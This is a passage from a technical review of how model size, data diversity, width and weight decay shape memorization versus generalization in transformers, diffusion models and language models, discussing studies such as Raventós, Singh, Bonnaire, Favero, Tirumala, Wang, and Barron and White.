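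Wurgaft and colleagues found a higher threshold with wider feedforward blocks. This also agrees with the two-threshold account, but doesn't show which threshold moved. A wider block might memorize faster, which would raise the lower threshold, or retrieve more tasks, which would raise the upper one.

Their trade-off between fit and complexity can also account for temporary generalization. If the benefit of a better fit builds up during training while the penalty for complexity stays the same, the more complex memorizing solution eventually replaces the generalizing one. This account less easily explains the experiment in which Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head. Slowing it doubled the threshold without changing how well each solution fits the data or how complex its computation is. A trade-off could explain this only if complexity included how long training takes to find a solution.

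### Width and depth in linear regression

The threshold in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* is closer to the upper one. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, and the transformer sees up to 16 noisy examples before predicting the weighted sum for a new input. A network that generalizes behaves like ridge regression, a standard method that can estimate any set of weights, while one that memorizes behaves like an estimator that considers only the training tasks.

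To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues doubled the amount of training data without adding new tasks. This moved the network's predictions on new tasks closer to ridge regression, the generalizing solution, if the number of tasks was above the threshold, and further from it if the number was below.

Below the threshold, the smaller network generalized only temporarily. Its predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The time to this turning point grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled it. With more than 1,024 tasks, the predictions continued to approach ridge regression for all two million steps. Training for two million steps instead of 500,000 did not move the threshold, which suggests that the threshold was not just a result of stopping early.

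The effect of size partly supports a storage limit. By the usual formula for a transformer's parameter count, the larger network had about eight times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its threshold was about eight times higher. Because Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks in factors of two, the true ratio between the thresholds could be anywhere from 4 to 16. Adding either depth or width to the smaller network raised its threshold, as the two-threshold account predicts.

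Widening the larger network had no effect, so the threshold can't be proportional to parameter count. Raventós and colleagues suggest that only the smaller network was in a range where capacity matters. In the reduced model of the Markov task, lengthening the task vector helped only until it was as long as a full table. A regression task has only eight weights, which might explain why widening a network that already had 128 units made no difference. But 64 units are also more than enough for eight weights, so width must have helped the smaller network in another way, perhaps by enlarging its feedforward blocks.

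Weight decay had the opposite effect from capacity. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, but the networks' predictions above it were then less accurate. The final threshold therefore depends on both the number of weights and how training limits their use.

### How long in-context learning lasts

Raising the upper threshold should make more datasets show temporary generalization, but it doesn't determine how quickly the generalizing solution fades on a given dataset. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured this fading directly in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their transformers received eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to classify. During training, each character always had the same label, and the context always included a labeled example of the character to classify. The network could therefore copy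 the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

To test in-context learning, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each sequence, so memorized labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and later declined, even though training loss kept falling. Their standard network had 12 layers and a width of 64, and some runs lasted 50 million steps. Earlier work on the same task had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the decline.

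Accuracy fell at similar rates at different depths, although a network with 18 layers reached a lower peak than one with 12. In wider networks, accuracy peaked higher and fell more gradually. Singh and colleagues used two random seeds per setting and saw no qualitative differences between seeds.

Memorization speed alone does not easily explain the result for width. When networks were trained either on data that only in-context learning could solve or on data that only recall could solve, width improved recall but did not consistently improve in-context learning. If faster memorization were all that mattered, wider networks should have lost in-context learning sooner.

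Singh and colleagues propose that the two circuits compete for space in the residual stream, the set of numbers that passes information from one layer to the next. A wider stream gives both circuits more room, so in-context learning can last longer while the network learns to recall labels. Gibson and colleagues describe the stream as limiting how many chains the network can memorize. Widening it could therefore both increase the network's capacity to memorize and reduce how much memorization interferes with the generalizing circuit. The character results agree with the two-threshold account that generalization can be temporary, but they suggest that the account needs to include this interference to predict how width affects how long generalization lasts.

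The effect of data diversity fits the account better. Increasing the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Singh and colleagues then kept the total at 256,000 labeled images and compared 12,800 characters with 20 images each to 1,600 characters with 160 images each. In-context learning was again stronger and faded more slowly with more characters, so the number of labels to memorize mattered more than the number of images.

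Weight decay could stop the decline for as long as the networks were trained. It slowed the decline when applied only to the feedforward layers or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This supports the idea that feedforward layers store much of the memorized information. It also fits Nguyen and Reddy's finding that in-context learning disappeared under a stronger penalty on the part of the network that reads the context. Too strong a penalty on all the weights brought the decline back, even though the network never learned to recall labels.

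The solution that replaces in-context learning may not be pure recall. Singh and colleagues noticed that their networks recalled a label better when it appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) later found that networks on a similar task eventually settled on a hybrid of recall and in-context learning, and that the strategies could help each other develop as well as compete. If a larger network learns a part that both solutions use more quickly, memorization and generalization could both develop sooner, and measuring how fast each develops alone would not show which one wins.

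## Evidence from diffusion models and language models

Photographs and ordinary text follow no exact rule, so researchers can't test whether a network has learned one. They look for other signs of generalization, such as realistic images that don't copy any training image. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, researchers have measured how a network's width changes the time it takes to generalize and the time it takes to memorize. The evidence from language models is less direct, because a model can predict a word correctly either because it memorized the passage or because it knows the language.

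### Telling a new image from a copy

A diffusion model trains on images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

In a diffusion model, the memorizing solution has a lower training loss than the generalizing one, whereas on modular arithmetic both can fit the training data perfectly. Suppose the training set has 1,000 faces and the model receives one of them with slight noise added. The best prediction of the original is whichever of the 1,000 faces is closest. A model that learned this perfectly would turn pure noise only into copies of those faces. A model that generates new faces has therefore not reached the lowest possible training loss, either because it can't represent the memorizing solution or because training ended too early.

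The usual test for copying compares the pixel-by-pixel distances from a generated image to its two nearest training images. The generated image counts as a copy if the nearest one is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, as with distances of 2 and 10. The test can miss copies of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest images are then about equally close.

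A blurred, unrecognizable image would also count as "not a copy", so researchers measure image quality separately. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower value is better.

### New faces first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained 18 diffusion models on 32-by-32-pixel grayscale photographs of celebrities. The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images and tested them for quality and copying.

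In models with a width of 32 and about 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after roughly 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps per image, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images. A model trained on 1,024 images produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies after 1.62 million steps.

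With more than a few hundred training images, the model generalizes first and memorizes later, which is the reverse of grokking. Each extra image lengthens the time between the two.

A fixed number of repetitions of each image can't be what triggers copying. With batches of 512 images, copying began after 300 steps per training image, when the model had processed each image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether this repetition was the cause by putting the whole training set in every batch, for sets of 128 to 512 images. Each step then used every image once, yet the memorization time still grew in proportion to the number of images, so doubling the dataset doubled the number of repetitions needed.

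### Width shortens both times

Bonnaire and colleagues compared widths of 16, 32 and 64, which correspond to about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Both times fell in inverse proportion to width. Their measurements give approximately

*T*(gen) = 3,000,000 / *W*

*T*(mem) = 9,600 *n* / *W*,

where *W* is the width and *n* is the number of training images. The constant in the second formula comes from the 300 steps per image at a width of 32. For 1,024 images, the formulas give these times:

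| Width | Steps to generalize | Steps until copying begins | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 188,000 | 614,000 | 427,000 |
| 32 | 94,000 | 307,000 | 213,000 |
| 64 | 47,000 | 154,000 | 107,000 |

Dividing one formula by the other removes the width. In all three models, copying takes 3.3 times as long to begin as generalization, so widening the model doesn't change which comes first. At every width, the two times are equal at about 310 training images, which agrees with the finding that this crossover hardly depends on the number of parameters.

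However, the number of steps in between does shrink, so comparing models at a fixed training length can be misleading. If all three models stopped at 175,000 steps, the narrowest would not quite have reached its best quality, the middle one would generate good new faces, and the widest would already produce copies. A researcher who looked only at these final models might conclude that large diffusion models memorize and smaller ones generalize.

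In the Markov-chain experiments by Park and colleagues, making transformers four times wider raised the number of chains needed for generalization 16-fold, whereas the crossover in the face models barely moved over a fourfold range of widths. One possible reason is that the transformer can memorize and generalize with partly separate circuits, which may speed up by different amounts, while in the diffusion model much the same weights may do both jobs. Neither study tested this explanation.

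The learning rate is a simpler possible explanation. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width. With common ways of setting the initial weights, a wider network's output then changes faster, because more weights contribute to each output and training moves all of them. Raising a small learning rate would likewise shorten the times to generalization and memorization by the same factor. The widest model may therefore have gone through the same stages as the narrowest, only faster.

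Their mathematical model is consistent with this. It is a two-layer network with *p* random features that stay fixed during training, and its output is divided by √*p* to remove the automatic speed-up from width. The error in each direction of weight space shrinks at a rate set by that direction's eigenvalue. Generalization depends on directions whose learning time stays constant as *p* and *n* grow. The memorization time is proportional to *p*/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the directions that store individual examples. When *p* is much larger than *n*, λ is roughly proportional to *p*/*n*, so *p* cancels and the memorization time is proportional to *n* alone. In this model, neither time depends on width once the network is large enough. Because its features are fixed, the model doesn't show how width affects feature learning.

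It does include a storage limit. Once the number of training examples exceeds *p*, the network can no longer represent the memorizing solution, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar limit in the image models. When trained for three or eight times *T*(gen), these models needed a larger dataset to avoid copying, and the researchers expect the required dataset size to level off at the storage limit for very long training. Model size could therefore matter in the long run even if it doesn't change the early crossover.

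How closely the two speed-ups match is uncertain. If memorization time fell as *W*^(−1.1) and generalization time as *W*^(−1), a fourfold increase in width would move the crossover by only about 15%, which would be hard to detect with three widths. A hundredfold increase would move it by about 60%. In a second set of experiments, on points from two eight-dimensional clusters, memorization time again fell in inverse proportion to width, but Bonnaire and colleagues call the effect of width on generalization time inconclusive.

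### Why more data delay copying

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same link between dataset size and memorization time in much larger models. They trained image models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small color photographs, with three runs per setting. After 262,144 steps, about 1% of the images from the model trained on 16,384 photographs were copies, while the models trained on 2,048 produced only copies. When training on the 16,384 photographs was stopped as the training and validation losses began to separate, the model produced no copies and its image quality was the best of the run.

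The relationship was regular enough that Favero and colleagues could use training sets of at most 2,048 images to predict the memorization time for 16,384 images to within 12%. They found the same proportional growth in a 165-million-parameter diffusion model for text and in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which they trained further on up to 8,192 captioned images.

They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same starting noise. Before copying began, the models generated nearly identical faces. The models must have learned something the sets had in common, since no face appeared in both. Later their outputs diverged, and each model's images became more like its own training set.

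Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model in which the features stay fixed. To memorize, a network has to learn a local correction around every training image that pulls slightly noisy versions back to it. With *P* images, each accounts for only 1/*P* of the training loss, so the signal for its correction is proportional to 1/*P*. The memorization time in this model is at least proportional to

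*P* / σ^ν,

where σ is the noise level and ν describes how smooth the network's learned functions are. The patterns that all images share receive a signal from the whole dataset, so the time to learn them doesn't depend on *P*. This also explains the full-batch result, because using every image in each step doesn't increase any one image's share of the loss.

Delaying memorization helps only if there is enough data to learn the rule. To test this, Favero and colleagues generated strings of eight symbols from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Learning all the rules should take about 4,096 strings. A diffusion model trained on 256 or 1,024 strings produced valid strings only by copying them from the training data. When trained on 16,384, it produced mostly valid new strings long before it began to copy. In a harder grammar with five levels, a model trained on too little data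 learned the lower levels but got the highest ones right only once it copied whole strings.

These experiments show that a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalize for a long time before it memorizes. They vary the amount of data but not the size of the model, so they don't show whether a larger model would memorize sooner.

The timing also describes typical training images. Large image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduce some of their training images. A photograph that occurs a hundred times in the training data has a hundred times the usual share of the loss, so by the same reasoning a model could start to copy it about a hundred times sooner.

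### Larger language models fit text in fewer passes

The best-known measurements for language models are older and come from *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022). Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first among all possible tokens, given the surrounding text. They recorded how many passes through the data each model needed to memorize a given share of the tokens, from 40% to 95%.

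Among models that predict the next token, larger ones needed fewer passes through the training data to memorize 90% of the tokens. Size made almost no difference at 40%, since every model got there within a few passes. Among models that fill in hidden tokens, smaller ones memorized faster at first, and larger ones overtook them when between 60% and 70% of the tokens were memorized.

The training settings changed with model size in a way that makes the result for next-token models more convincing. The learning rate fell from 0.0006 in the smallest model to 0.0001 in the largest, and the batch grew from half a million tokens to two million. One pass through the data therefore gave the smallest model about 206 updates and the largest about 52. The largest model needed fewer passes even though it made a quarter as many updates per pass at a sixth of the learning rate. Tirumala and colleagues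 also tested some of the model sizes with the same learning rate for all of them, and the larger ones were still faster.

A larger model can train in fewer passes and still use more computation. The largest model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would have to finish in about a hundredth as many passes to use the same amount of computation. It is also both deeper (40 layers versus 12) and wider (5,120 versus 768), so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

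The definition of memorization is a greater problem, because it counts every correctly predicted training token as memorized. A model that ranks "are" first after "The keys to the cabinet" may know English grammar rather than remember the sentence. Larger models correctly predicted more training tokens before their predictions on new text started to get worse, but better grammar and general knowledge could account for much of that difference.

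Tirumala and colleagues isolated storage more clearly by putting a unique document number in front of every training passage. The smallest model then memorized faster, even compared with a model that had the same numbers in its vocabulary but didn't use them. A number that belongs to one passage can't help with any other, so at least this gain came from storing individual passages. They ran the test at only one size, so it doesn't show whether larger models store passages faster. Morris and colleagues' comparison with a reference model is better suited to that question.

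### Whether larger models forget less

Tirumala and colleagues measured forgetting by pausing normal training, training the model once on a set of held-out passages, and then returning to the normal data. Accuracy on these passages dropped quickly at first and then leveled off. It settled at a higher level in larger models, which they interpret as less forgetting.

However, the passages came from the same Wikipedia collection as the training data, so a model that had never trained on them would still predict many of their tokens. Larger models usually predict new text better, which alone would raise the final level. Suppose a small model gets 35% of the tokens right without training on the passages and settles at 36% after training on them and forgetting, while a large model goes from 45% to 46%. The large model has a higher final level, but both have kept a gain of one percentage point.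 The comparison should therefore subtract each model's accuracy without training on the passages.

Tirumala and colleagues also trained the smallest model on the passages several times. The final level rose by about one percentage point when the repetitions came in a row, and changed by only about a tenth of a point when they were spaced out. Most of the level therefore probably reflects general knowledge of the language rather than memory of the passages. The finding that larger models forget less may be correct, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

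### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, returned to artificial data but kept a standard language-model design to distinguish learning a rule from memorizing answers. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. Two linked facts imply a third. For example, if Ann's employer is Bo and Bo was born in Rome, then Ann's employer was born in Rome. They trained the transformer on all the single facts and some of the implied ones, then tested whether it could infer the remaining implied facts without writing out the intermediate step.

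With 7.2 implied facts for each individual fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it answered at most 9% of the held-out questions correctly. It approached perfect accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes through the data.

The ratio of implied facts to single facts strongly affected this delay. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 97% on held-out questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what each solution has to store. A memorizing network stores all the single facts and all the implied facts, which comes to 8.2 items per single fact at a ratio of 7.2 and 19 at a ratio of 18. A generalizing network needs at most two copies of each single fact, one in its lower layers for the first step and one in its upper layers for the second.

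Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed changed neither quantity, and the learning curves stayed nearly the same when plotted against passes through the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters more than the amount. Models trained on larger datasets still took more steps to generalize, since each pass through the data takes more steps.

They then trained larger models at ratios of 5.4, 9 and 18. These converged in fewer steps but otherwise behaved like the original model. Storage was never scarce, so the result concerns learning speed. The original network has about 57 million parameters outside its embedding table, and its training answers contain about 8 million bits at the highest ratio. Even at the low storage rate that Song and Ye measured, the answers would fill less than a fifth of the network's capacity. Wang and colleagues don't report whether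 the delay between fitting and generalizing shrank by the same factor as the total time.

Even after two million steps, the network couldn't answer questions that required combining two facts it had only trained on separately, never as part of an implied fact. Nothing in training had rewarded storing a second copy of those facts in its upper layers. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper halves of the network share the same weights, it slowly learned to answer these questions too, even though it had half as many distinct layer weights.

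### A tiny model that extrapolates

Barron and White (2025) report the result most at odds with this in *Too Big to Think*. They trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, written out as characters. They held back four of the 200 possible expressions: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. In a separate experiment, the models had to memorize 50 capital cities. The parameter counts in the table are for the arithmetic experiment.

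| Parameters | Held-out arithmetic correct | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White attribute the smallest model's success to its limited storage.

The test is very narrow because the 40 attempts are the same four questions asked ten times each, and the results don't include a range over random seeds. The score in the table is the best from regular checks during training, and those checks included the held-out questions. Still, the smallest model reached a perfect score at several checks, and did so again when all models used the same weight decay and no dropout. But it hadn't learned addition in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new sums right and about 5% of the new subtractions. It may have inferred the held-out answers from neighboring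 sums, such as 5 + 6 and 5 + 8.

Limited storage also does not explain the results when the models trained on arithmetic and capitals together. The model with about 5,000 parameters could no longer store everything. It recalled 88% of the capitals and got about 95% of the arithmetic right, but still missed all four held-out questions. If a shortage of space were enough to produce the rule, this model would likely have learned it.

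Learning speed is another possible explanation. The 196 training answers contain about 800 bits. If the models store as much per parameter as Song and Ye's transformers, these answers would fill about 70% of the smallest model's capacity and about 20% of the next smallest's. Memorization becomes extremely slow when a network is about 70% full, so the smallest model may have found the pattern before it could have memorized the answers. These estimates are rough because Barron and White used little or no weight decay and their models may store more per parameter.

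The largest model adds little to the comparison. Its learning rate was a thousandth of that used for the three smaller models, even in the experiment that equalized weight decay and dropout. Barron and White extended its training to 1.5 million steps to look for grokking, but cut the learning rate by another factor of ten. At that rate, with a weight decay of 0.1, the penalty alone would shrink the weights by only about 14% over the whole run. In Kataria's experiments on modular arithmetic, the weights had typically shrunk to 42% of their earlier size by the time a network generalized. A longer run or a higher learning rate might therefore have produced a different result.

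The comparison among the three smaller models is fairer because they shared a learning rate. The one with 5,260 parameters correctly answered a couple of the held-out additions early in training, then lost this ability within 5,000 steps. This resembles the temporary generalization of transformers that learn in context. With a table of 200 entries, a larger network may have too little data to learn the rule instead of memorizing, whereas Wang and colleagues' networks had hundreds of thousands of examples that favored learning the rule.

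### Limits of the evidence from large models

Large language models usually train on most of their text once or a few times. During a first pass, every batch is new to the model, so it is almost equally accurate on training text and unseen text. Without a difference between the two, researchers can't measure a generalization delay.

The second dataset in the study by Tirumala and colleagues contains 39 billion tokens, too many for repeated passes, so they measured accuracy on whichever batch the model was training on. A single pass takes about 78,000 updates at the smallest model's batch size, and some of their runs stopped at 30,000, before completing one pass. For those smaller models, what they call memorization is close to accuracy on new text. The faster progress of larger models on this dataset is therefore evidence about generalization at least as much as about storage. They also plotted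 this progress against the number of updates, although each update of the largest model used four times as much text as one of the smallest.

Some passages in such a corpus repeat many times. A model can store a widely copied license text word for word while it learns grammar from sentences that occur only once. A single memorization time or generalization time for the whole model would average over these different cases.

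Results from artificial data are hard to apply to large language models because they depend on so many passes through the data. At a ratio of 7.2, the rule for combining facts took more than 1,000 passes to learn, far more than a large language model normally makes. At a ratio of 18, it took fewer than 20. Whether a large model learns such a rule in ordinary training may therefore depend on how often its training text states the consequences of the facts it contains, which nobody controls in a corpus from the web.

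The learning rate complicates every comparison of model sizes, whether or not it varies with size. The larger language models were trained with lower learning rates, so differences between sizes could come from either factor. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, which may have made the wider models learn faster for reasons unrelated to their capacity.

Researchers could also plant invented facts in ordinary training text. Some facts would be random, so a model could learn them only by memorizing them. Others would follow from a rule, and researchers would hold some of these out of training. They could repeat both kinds a known number of times and train models of several widths, measuring memorization and generalization separately in the same run. If wider models learned the random facts sooner but the held-out facts no sooner, size would favor memorization in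 realistic training too. If both sped up equally, the language models would behave like the diffusion models trained on faces.
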